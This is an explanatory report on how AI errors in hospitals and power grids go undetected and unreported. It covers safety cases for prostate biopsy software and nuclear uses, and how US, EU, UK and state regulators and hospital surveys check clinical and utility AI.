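Some AI errors can't be detected from a single case. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns an 80% chance to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. The model is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time has no malfunction to report. To find the error, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

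### ECRI's rankings for 2026

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, ranked AI first on two lists in 2026. The misuse of chatbots topped its list of technology hazards in January. In March, the use of AI in diagnosis topped its list of wider patient safety concerns, according to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026). These rankings do not mean that AI injures more patients than anything else.

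ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) explains that the list reflects the organisation's judgement about what needs attention now. The hazards are not necessarily the most common or the most severe. Staff nominate topics using incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and problem reports. ECRI's specialists and outside advisers then choose ten, considering:

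- how severe the harm could be
- how often the hazard occurs
- how many places or people it could affect
- how hard it is to recognise
- how much publicity it is likely to attract
- whether people can prevent it

Every hazard on the list must be at least partly preventable, but meeting any one of the other criteria can be enough for inclusion. A hazard that is difficult to detect could therefore be listed even if few injuries have been recorded. Press coverage can also help put a hazard on the list, so a hazard's ranking and the headlines about that hazard are not independent evidence.

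Some of the evidence behind the chatbot ranking came from ECRI's own tests. In one, its staff asked a chatbot whether they could place a return electrode, which carries current away from the body during electrosurgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that the chatbot wrongly approved this placement, which could burn the patient. The test shows that a chatbot can give dangerous advice about equipment, but not how often this happens or whether any hospital has followed such advice.

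### Why events go unreported

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. The free, confidential service has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they also alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI said no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often that output reaches patients.

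It also published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey did not count how often people used the tools, so these figures are not error rates. The large share who were unsure matters because people cannot report errors they do not recognise.

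About half of patient safety events in hospitals go unreported, according to US Inspector General data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). ECRI attributes this to complicated reporting systems and staff's fear of blame. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that people may not know how to report a problem, or may not realise that a device was involved.

This last problem is likely to be worse with AI. If software misses a faint tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the case may just look difficult. If a sepsis alert never appears, the nurse sees no error to report. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone, so the manufacturer never learns that it performs badly.

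Suppose staff notice half of the AI errors that harm patients, recognise the AI's part in 30% of those, and report half of the ones they recognise. Then 7.5% of harmful errors would lead to a report (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). If the AI had harmed ten patients, there would be a 46% chance of no reports (0.925¹⁰).

Easier forms and protection from blame would increase the last of these three shares but do little for the first two. To increase those, hospitals need to store the AI's predictions and compare them with patients' outcomes, as in a silent trial. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to regulators every three months on a model's performance and on major changes to its training data or the way hospitals use it. These reports could reveal a gradual decline in performance that no individual doctor would notice.

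### AI failures in energy

Heymann and colleagues mention large-scale failures of systems that automate energy-related payments to consumers, citing a 2023 report by the Digital Future Society on automated decisions in Spain's public sector. They do not say how many households the failures affected. Automated decision systems can follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, so this example may not involve machine learning. A payment error can leave a poor household unable to pay its bill, which is a very different harm from a city losing its electricity.

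It is not known whether AI has ever contributed to a power cut, and public records are badly suited to answering the question. Engineers can usually use recordings from the grid to reconstruct which lines failed and in what order, but the recordings do not show why an operator made a particular decision. For example, an AI forecast of demand could be too low on a cold evening, leaving the grid short of reserves and forcing the operator to disconnect some customers. The official report might accurately give the cause as unexpectedly high demand without mentioning that AI produced the forecast.

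Outsiders may not know that the utility was using AI, as the Connecticut attorney general complained. The utility itself may be unable to reconstruct what the system did.

Public incident databases cannot fill this gap alone, because they depend heavily on news stories. For example, one of the TruDi strokes happened in May 2023, but the AI Incident Database (2026) had no entry on it until June 2026, four months after Reuters reported the case. If investigators of a power cut do not mention AI, journalists probably will not either, and the database will have no entry.

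A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. If AI has contributed to *k* power cuts and each has a chance *r* of producing a report that mentions AI, then, assuming the cases are independent:

chance of no reports = (1 − *r*)ᵏ

Suppose each power cut that AI helps to cause has an independent chance *r* of being reported as involving AI. If *r* is 50%, there is only a 3% chance that five such power cuts would all go unreported, so an empty record would be reassuring. If *r* is 5%, the chance is 77%. If nobody records AI's part in power cuts, *r* is zero and the record will be empty however many AI has helped to cause.

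Heymann and colleagues suggest that regulators could require energy companies to register their AI systems, or to notify the authorities about them much as they do for cybersecurity incidents. With a register, investigators would know where to look and how many systems are in use. The register would also support the researchers' ranking method, since they suggest using past malfunctions to choose its risk criteria.

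To establish what AI contributed to a particular power cut, investigators would also need a log of the AI system's software version, inputs and output, and of the operator's response. They could then replay the event in a simulator with a correct forecast or different advice to see whether the power cut would still have happened.

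## Safety cases

By this stage, a hospital or utility may have a hazard log, test scores, silent trial results and incident reports. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the system. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that decision, so that other people can check it and the owner can tell when it no longer holds.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

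A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this sepsis alert is safe enough for adult wards at this hospital", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence from the argument, which is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The table shows one imaginary sub-claim about the sepsis alert.

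| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The alert flags at least 60% of sepsis cases before staff suspect sepsis |
| Evidence | In a silent trial, it did so in 260 of 400 cases (65%) |
| Argument | The trial used the same wards, software version and threshold as the planned use |
| Assumption | Blood results will reach the software as quickly as they did in the trial |
| Condition for lapse | The supplier changes the model, or the hospital changes the threshold |

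Someone can accept the evidence and still reject the claim. If the hospital starts sending blood samples to an outside laboratory that takes two hours longer, the trial's record of 260 cases is still correct, but it no longer shows that the alert will come in time.

### The case for the biopsy software

Jia and colleagues wrote their safety case for the prostate biopsy software after mapping the hospital's workflow and identifying the eight hazards described earlier. Their top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of using the software in that hospital. They divided this claim into four branches.

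| Risk to control | Main measures |
|---|---|
| The software does not flag a slide with cancer | Supplier's tests and clinical validation, training, instructions that the pathologist decides, an additional stain, a unique link to each patient's results |
| The software flags a healthy slide | The same measures, plus the highlighted point, which the pathologist can inspect |
| The highlight, map or cancer grade is wrong | Supplier's tests, training and instructions, plus the map as a check on the highlight |
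| The result is late | Automatic retries, error messages, and a return to reading without AI |

The safety case applies only to that hospital. Three NHS trusts used the software, and each connected it to the trust's computers differently. One exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud. Jia and colleagues warn that pathologists who must move between separate systems could match a slide to the wrong patient, so another trust could not simply copy the argument about the unique link.

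Approval in another country is also limited evidence of safety. The US regulator approved the cancer detection software only as a second check, after the pathologist has made a judgement. The UK version may also be used during the first reading, as it was in this hospital. It includes the map, which the US version lacked. Three of the eight hazards come from the map.

The published case has an argument but little evidence. Jia and colleagues marked all five of the lowest-level claims "to be developed" and expected the wider evaluation and the local safety teams to supply the evidence. The case therefore shows what the hospital would need to prove before it could rely on the top claim.

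Jia and colleagues describe one slide on which the software highlighted healthy tissue although there was a 0.6 mm tumour elsewhere. The map marked the tumour, along with some healthy tissue. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist who had correctly identified cancer changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing a misplaced highlight. The researchers nevertheless rated the severity of misplaced highlights as negligible, because pathologists now have the map and had still found the cancer in the cases seen so far. They would revise this rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

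### Testing the missed-cancer branch

This is the full branch for missed cancers:

- **Top claim:** Sufficient controls are in place for the risks of using the software in this hospital.
  - **Branch:** The hospital controls the risk that the software does not flag a slide with cancer.
    - **Model error:** Testing, validation, instructions, training and the additional stain control the risk of a wrong result from the model. *Evidence: to be developed.*
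    - **Mismatch:** The unique link prevents the hospital from matching a result to the wrong patient. *Evidence: to be developed.*

One way to test the branch is to ask what would make each part false.

| What the branch relies on | What would make it false | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's tests apply here | The laboratory stains its slides differently | Test the software on the hospital's own slides, including very small tumours |
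| Pathologists find cancers that the software misses | They search less carefully when the software finds nothing | Include slides with known software errors in a reading test |
| The additional stain reveals missed cancers | Nobody orders it because the slide looks normal | Count how often pathologists ordered it for cancers the software missed |
| The link leads to the right result | Someone labelled the glass slide wrongly before scanning | Trace a sample of slides from the biopsy to the result |

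The first objection is realistic. Jia and colleagues cite research in which staining affected another prostate cancer model more than the choice of scanner did. The supplier does not adjust its software for each hospital, so local testing is the only way to find such a problem before it affects patients.

The measures against model error are also less independent than they look, because training, instructions and the additional stain all depend on the same pathologist. Suppose the software misses 2% of slides with cancer and a pathologist working alone misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.1% of these slides. But pathologists sometimes overlook small areas of cancer, and another study cited in the paper found that AI tends to miss small tumours too. If the pathologist misses half of the slides that the software misses, both miss 1%, ten times as many.

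The conclusion also depends on the team's rating of the likelihood of a missed cancer as low. The team rated the severity as death or permanent harm, which combines with a low likelihood to give a moderate risk. A medium likelihood would give a major risk, which the team considers unacceptable. As in the NHS matrix, no number separates low from medium, so a hospital could not tell from its own error count when the rating should change. The scale also describes a moderate risk as one where "non-serious injury" is possible, which does not fit a missed cancer.

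Finally, an argument built around a list of hazards does not cover hazards missing from the list. For example, growing reliance on the software is not one of the eight hazards, though Jia and colleagues discuss it as a subject for future work.

They also propose monitoring after launch. The hospital would look for changes in its data and the model's performance, record every AI result and final diagnosis, and note why pathologists disagreed with the software. It would use regular audits to update the hazard log, training or software. This would reveal many errors, but the hospital would still need the follow-up of clear biopsies mentioned earlier to find cancers that both the software and the pathologist missed.

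### AMLAS and the machine learning model

"The supplier tested the model" is a short phrase for what should be a long argument. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, divides that argument into six stages:

1. **Scope:** The team describes the model's job and how its errors could contribute to a hazard.
2. **Requirements:** The team turns the hazard into something measurable, such as missing no more than one in 100 slides with a tumour of at least 0.5 mm.
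3. **Data:** The team shows that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. **Learning:** The developers justify their choice of model and how they trained it.
5. **Verification:** Testers check the requirements using data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deployment:** The team shows that the model still meets the requirements inside the complete system, and that the system can cope with its errors.

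Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage. For example, if the team tests the kidney model with the hospital's live images in the deployment stage, it should find the file format problem that disabled the model in Toronto.

AMLAS works best when the team can define a correct output, which is easier for a slide than for a chatbot's advice. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of large general-purpose models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and may have no agreed right answer to test it against. They propose reusable templates for such cases, including one for arguing that an AI system adds no unacceptable risk compared with the existing process.

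Comparing an AI with the existing process is weak evidence of safety if nobody has checked whether that process is safe. In the first Penda study, for example, the AI could have counted as "no worse" with treatment errors in more than half of visits.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for the most advanced AI models rely too heavily on testers finding no dangerous behaviour just before release. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they also have to show that they made safe decisions throughout its design. By the same reasoning, a hospital should ask an AI supplier not only for a test score but also how it chose its training data and dealt with the hazards it found.

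### Nuclear safety cases with AI

Britain introduced formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Operators of nuclear sites must show that they have reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable over the plant's whole life. They normally rely on several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a disaster.

AI is hard to fit into this kind of argument. In a 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its Canadian and American counterparts concluded that no method existed for calculating the probability that an AI component would fail. They also thought most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Safety would therefore have to come largely from the equipment around the AI,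 such as a simpler device that limits its output.

The regulators warned that AI with no obvious safety role can still create a hazard. For example, an AI system might recommend less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the turbine then shut down unexpectedly more often, the reactor would have to as well, which would put extra demands on its safety systems.

The ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* gives an example of safety that does not depend on the AI. In 2023, regulators and companies met to discuss mock safety cases for two uses of AI. One was a robot arm that would handle highly radioactive material inside a sealed box. The key change they identified was to build a container that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. Engineers can calculate the container's strength, so they would not need to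 prove that the AI never makes a wrong movement. They would still have to deal with other hazards, such as extra radioactive dust.

The biopsy software has no equivalent of that wall. Its main backup is a pathologist, who may become less careful because of the AI. A grid operator could come closer to the nuclear approach by having a conventional program block any switching action that fails the N-1 check.

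The 2023 participants also recommended introducing AI in phases and locking its algorithms so that nobody could change them without approval. They thought a system that keeps learning in use could serve as a non-safety aid but probably could not be justified in a safety role.

### Welds and waste in the 2026 sandbox

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second exercise, which ended in March 2026. The mock safety cases had three main claims: the requirements are good enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

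In one example, an AI model would find defects in X-ray images of welds, and a second model would classify them as acceptable or unacceptable. A radiographer would review every image flagged as having an unacceptable defect, but only a sample of the others. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting an unacceptable defect, shown with 95% confidence.

By the same calculation as for Utah's pilots, a perfect score on 29 independent defects would be enough to show this (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, below 5%). With one miss, the test would need 46 defects. But good manufacturers produce few serious defects, so the company might have to use artificial ones and show that they resemble real ones. It would also have to test the two models together. If each correctly handled 90% of the unacceptable defects and their errors were independent, only 81% would reach the radiographer.

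In another example, AI would help to separate intermediate-level nuclear waste from less radioactive waste. The current manual process puts no items in the wrong category, and the companies want to maintain that standard, but the AI's detection performance is only about 80%. A separate, non-AI gamma detector would check the items that the AI identifies, but if it checked only those, it would miss any that the AI overlooked. The safety case would therefore have to cover what happens to unidentified items. Treating them all as the more hazardous kind would be safe but expensive.

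ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would conflict with existing nuclear regulation. It stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position and that the outcome would depend on the detailed designs.

Adelard's research for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), similarly concluded that AI components cannot currently be made as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest uses. AI could still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The 2024 joint paper gives the example of a robot that protects workers from radiation.

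### Criticisms and replies

The oldest criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook signs that it is not. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed serious design faults.

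Feakins and colleagues discuss this problem as "paper safety". Greenblatt, a critic, thinks AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout a system's development. This fairly describes good practice, but Nimrod shows that people can produce a safety case without doing the work behind it.

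Independent review is one protection. Two of the seven people who wrote the biopsy case worked for the software's supplier, and another leads the study evaluating the software. Their knowledge helped find hazards, but someone with no stake in the launch would be better placed to challenge the result. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check each safety case for missing or unreliable evidence, and check whether the safeguards still work.

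Another protection is to write down the arguments against each claim, as in the table for missed cancers. Safety engineers call these arguments defeaters. The people writing the safety case keep each one in it until they have evidence against it, so a reviewer can see which doubts remain. They may choose objections that are easy to answer, so it helps to have an outsider write some.

Critics also object that safety cases rarely state how confident their authors are. If a top claim depends on five independent sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only 77% (0.95⁵). Participants in the 2023 nuclear exercise worried that attaching a reliability number to an AI component could encourage the wrong behaviour. Authors can avoid inventing such a number by assuming that the AI always fails, as in the earlier example of the grid stability checker.

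The third main criticism is that AI models change faster than the documents about them. ONR says companies do not need to completely revalidate a model after every change, but should assess whether the change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or later safety functions. It also expects a new assessment when a company moves an AI system to a different use.

Triggers for reassessment can be events, such as a new software version, scanner or stain, or they can be statistical. Suppose the biopsy safety case assumes that the software misses 1% of slides with cancer, and pathologists find cancer on about 200 slides a month. The hospital would expect the software to have missed about two of these. It could decide in advance to reopen the safety case if the software missed six or more in any month.

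| True share of cancer slides missed | Chance of six or more misses in a month | Average time until the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1.7% | 5 years |
| 3% | About 55% | 2 months |

The rule would therefore cause few unnecessary reviews and usually detect a threefold increase quickly. Detecting a smaller increase would require a stricter limit, which would cause more unnecessary reviews.

These triggers do not cover unannounced updates, which Lee and colleagues consider a particular problem with large language models. A hospital that depends on such a model could run the same test cases every week and suspend the relevant part of the safety case if the answers changed more than usual.

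## What regulators require and what hospitals and utilities check

Outside the nuclear industry and the NHS, few hospitals or power companies have to write a safety case for an AI tool. Medical regulators mostly ask the manufacturer for evidence before sale. Electricity regulators mostly hold the operator responsible for results, whatever software it uses. Both approaches leave much of the local testing to the buyer.

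### Clearance by similarity in the United States

Most AI medical devices in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

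To get FDA clearance, developers of software that reads mammograms usually test it on stored images. The FDA can ask for clinical data but rarely requires a new trial on patients. A moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate (a similar device already legally on the market) can take the De Novo route, as Paige's prostate software did in 2021, and then serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires a clinical trial.

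Comparing a product with its predicate saves regulators from starting afresh, but small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose the first product finds 90% of cancers, and each successor may find up to one percentage point fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor could find only 85%, even though every product passed its comparison. A fixed minimum would prevent this. Clearance also applies to the product in general, so a hospital with unusual scanners or patients learns little from it about how well the product is likely to work there.

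### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application instead. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and why their benefits outweigh their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

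A plan for mammogram software might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. The plan could not extend the software from routine screening to women who already have a lump, because that would change the intended use.

The test in the plan can become weaker with repeated use. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the results are independent. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

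Hospitals also need notice of each update, so that they can repeat their own tests.

### Decision support outside device regulation

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors such as heart monitors.
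- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism, including from the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought it imposed conditions with no basis in the law and held back new products. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January.

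The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The developer will often be the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA's examples show that small differences can determine whether it intends to enforce the rules.

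| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
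| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

Urgency matters because a clinician may have no time to check the software's reasoning, so a sepsis alert that calls for action within hours would probably still count as a device. Software that advises patients or their carers also counts as a device, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some of these products.

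The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. In the skin disease study described earlier, physicians did check the AI's sources, but a source that seemed to support a wrong answer often misled them. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data, validation results and any missing patient information. Such a description would help a careful reader, but no regulator checks it before the product goes on sale.

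The day after it issued the first 2026 version, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 29 January version still lists that guidance among the policies the FDA intends to be consistent with, so developers may not know what evidence the agency now expects.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

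The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk. This class includes medical software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

For electricity, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating the supply. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure. A program that disconnects a damaged line before it starts a fire would probably qualify. An ordinary demand forecast might not, even though a bad one could leave the grid short of power. Mondaq (2026) advises power generators with European operations or customers to check whether their systems count as high-risk.

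The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control data quality, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Hospitals and utilities must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs. An outside body checks medical devices, but the provider of an electricity system can generally assess its own compliance.

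None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Medical AI must still comply with EU device law.

The Act will also require providers to report serious incidents. They will normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Device manufacturers already have similar duties under device law, so for them the Act mainly adds reports of violations of fundamental rights. The deadlines will not help if nobody realises that AI was involved, which is a common problem with incident reports.

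### The UK's AI Airlock and national commission

Great Britain still regulates medical software under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Products in the lowest risk class can go on the market without an independent assessment. Once a hospital buys a product, the NHS hazard process covers how the hospital sets it up and uses it.

The MHRA started the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out what evidence it should require for AI that fits these rules poorly. In this regulatory sandbox, companies test products with the regulator and the NHS under supervision. One of the first projects was a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI in hospitals for changes in performance. Companies that take part still have to meet the ordinary device rules before they can sell their products.

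The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, advises on how the rules should change, including for products whose performance varies between hospitals or after an update. Its advice does not change the law by itself, so products must still meet the 2002 regulations.

### Reliability rules for the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. The standards require results, such as surviving the loss of a major component, and apply whether or not the operator uses AI. According to Mondaq, regulators can penalise unintentional violations as well as intentional ones. It is less clear how they would treat a violation that began with an AI decision.

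NERC's cybersecurity standards affect AI more directly. A system that can reach the grid's critical computers must meet strict requirements for access, software changes and checks for weaknesses. The utility has to control and record each change, which is hard when a supplier updates its model often. Utilities therefore have a reason to prefer a fixed version, which is also easier to test.

None of this requires a utility to show in advance that a model's advice is accurate. The reliability standards also generally exclude local distribution lines, which state commissions regulate. According to Mondaq, no state commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026.

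Companies can also break market rules by accident. If several generators use similar AI models to set their bids, the bids might move together and the companies could face accusations of collusion, even without any agreement between them.

### Nuclear plants and industrial control systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies its existing safety rules to AI instead of relying on a separate AI licence. Under these rules, a plant can change its equipment or procedures without prior approval only if the change passes certain tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, or make a new type of accident possible. A document-search tool passes these tests far more easily than AI that adjusts a safety system.

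The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from software that informs a person's decision to software that acts without human involvement. Regulators would need to scrutinize higher levels more closely. A plant would struggle to show that AI in a safety role increases accident frequency only minimally, because there is no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail.

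In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries published guidance for industry on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The agencies recommend that operators understand the AI's particular risks, decide whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep people in charge and plan for it to fail safely. They advise against using language models to make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, so utilities have to follow it only where another rule requires the same thing.

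### State inquiries into utilities' AI

Arizona was the first state to open a formal inquiry into how utilities use AI. In *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), the Arizona Corporation Commission asks electricity, gas and larger water companies about uses such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission expected AI to make services more efficient, and wanted to know how companies could use it securely. It held a workshop on 21 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service, but the inquiry did not require companies to test anything.

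New York went further on 17 September 2026 by ordering gas, water and electric utilities to report on their AI twice a year, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. National Grid told WXXI News that it would supply an inventory. The state will use the information to decide what regulation it needs.

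An inventory is a necessary start, because a regulator cannot request test results for a system it doesn't know about. But an inventory shows how widely AI is used and does not measure its safety. A utility could accurately report that it uses AI to forecast demand without saying how large the forecast's worst errors are.

The Connecticut petition for a similar review asks for more detail. Keller (2026) reported in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that the petition cites statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. According to WSHU, the petitioners want to know about each system, the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside suppliers involved. These answers would help a regulator choose which systems to inspect, but it would still need evidence of how well the oversight works.

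Even an honest inventory may be incomplete. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) argues that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, because suppliers build it into other products. A manager who thinks the company has bought an ordinary maintenance program may leave it off the list.

### Surveys of US hospitals

The best figures on hospitals come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They found that 81% used some form of AI. The share using generative AI, which produces text or other content, had risen from 32% to 77% in a year.

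Many common uses of AI get little or no federal review before a hospital adopts them. The last column of this table shows how the US device rules apply to typical products.

| Use | Hospitals | Likely position under US device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from consultations | 73% | Usually outside them if the software only documents the visit |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | A device if the decision is urgent or the software analyses continuous sensor signals |
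| Helping to interpret images | 55% | A device |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | Outside them if the software meets all four conditions |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% | A device if it gives medical recommendations, but not if it only books appointments |

The hospital may be the only organisation besides the supplier that checks note-taking software for invented symptoms or wrong doses. The survey records whether a hospital uses such software, but not how many errors reach patients' records.

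Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive AI models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The federal health IT office reported higher figures for 2024, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

These figures, which appear to show rapid progress, depend on what counts as a hospital that tests its AI. Hospitals report in the survey what proportion of their models they have evaluated on local data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital only if it evaluated most or all of its models. A hospital that tested two of its ten models would not count under that rule, but would in an analysis that accepted any testing.

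The survey also doesn't define what counts as testing for accuracy, so hospitals could truthfully say they had done it after very different checks. One hospital might run a model for six months without showing its alerts to staff and compare those alerts with patients' outcomes, while another might check 50 old records.

The survey is voluntary, and the chief information officer typically completes it, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. That person may know which software the hospital bought but not whether ward staff checked it, and may want the hospital to look careful. The answers also come without test reports that an outsider could examine.

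The results are also uncertain because only 55% of hospitals responded in 2025. Richwine and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond, based on size, ownership, location and similar features. This corrects for differences in those features but not for differences in interest in AI. If 81% of responding hospitals used AI but only 60% of the others did, the true share would be about 72% (0.55 × 81 + 0.45 × 60).

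### Checks before and after launch

In *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, hospital executives describe a wide range of checks. Valley Health System in New Jersey makes suppliers complete a questionnaire about a model's design, bias, retraining and hallucinations, and an internal group then assesses the risk. WakeMed in North Carolina begins with small pilots among interested clinicians. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into three risk levels, so a scheduling assistant gets a lighter review than software that influences diagnosis.

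These steps are sensible, but they vary in what they can reveal. A questionnaire records what the supplier says but doesn't test its software. Clinicians who volunteer for a pilot may be more alert to errors than the colleagues who get the tool later. The executives chose what to describe, so their accounts may reflect the best practice in their hospitals.

There is even less evidence about what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the system afterwards. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that covers the system from design to maintenance.

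Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once software goes live is stronger than the evidence allows. A study may not mention oversight because it was about something else, and clinicians may still check each output informally. Twelve studies are also a small sample. Even if 22% of all projects had formal oversight, a random sample of twelve fully reported projects would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

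The result is still worrying because it concerns the period after launch, when models drift, suppliers send updates and staff become less careful. In the 2024 hospital survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring during this period, but that can mean just a technician watching a performance chart. With formal oversight by clinicians, a nurse could also report an alert that keeps coming too late to someone with the authority to switch it off.

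### The burden on small organisations

The supplier usually pays for the tests that support regulatory clearance, while the hospital pays for local testing. A large hospital group can spread that cost over many sites, but an independent hospital has to do much the same work for far fewer patients.

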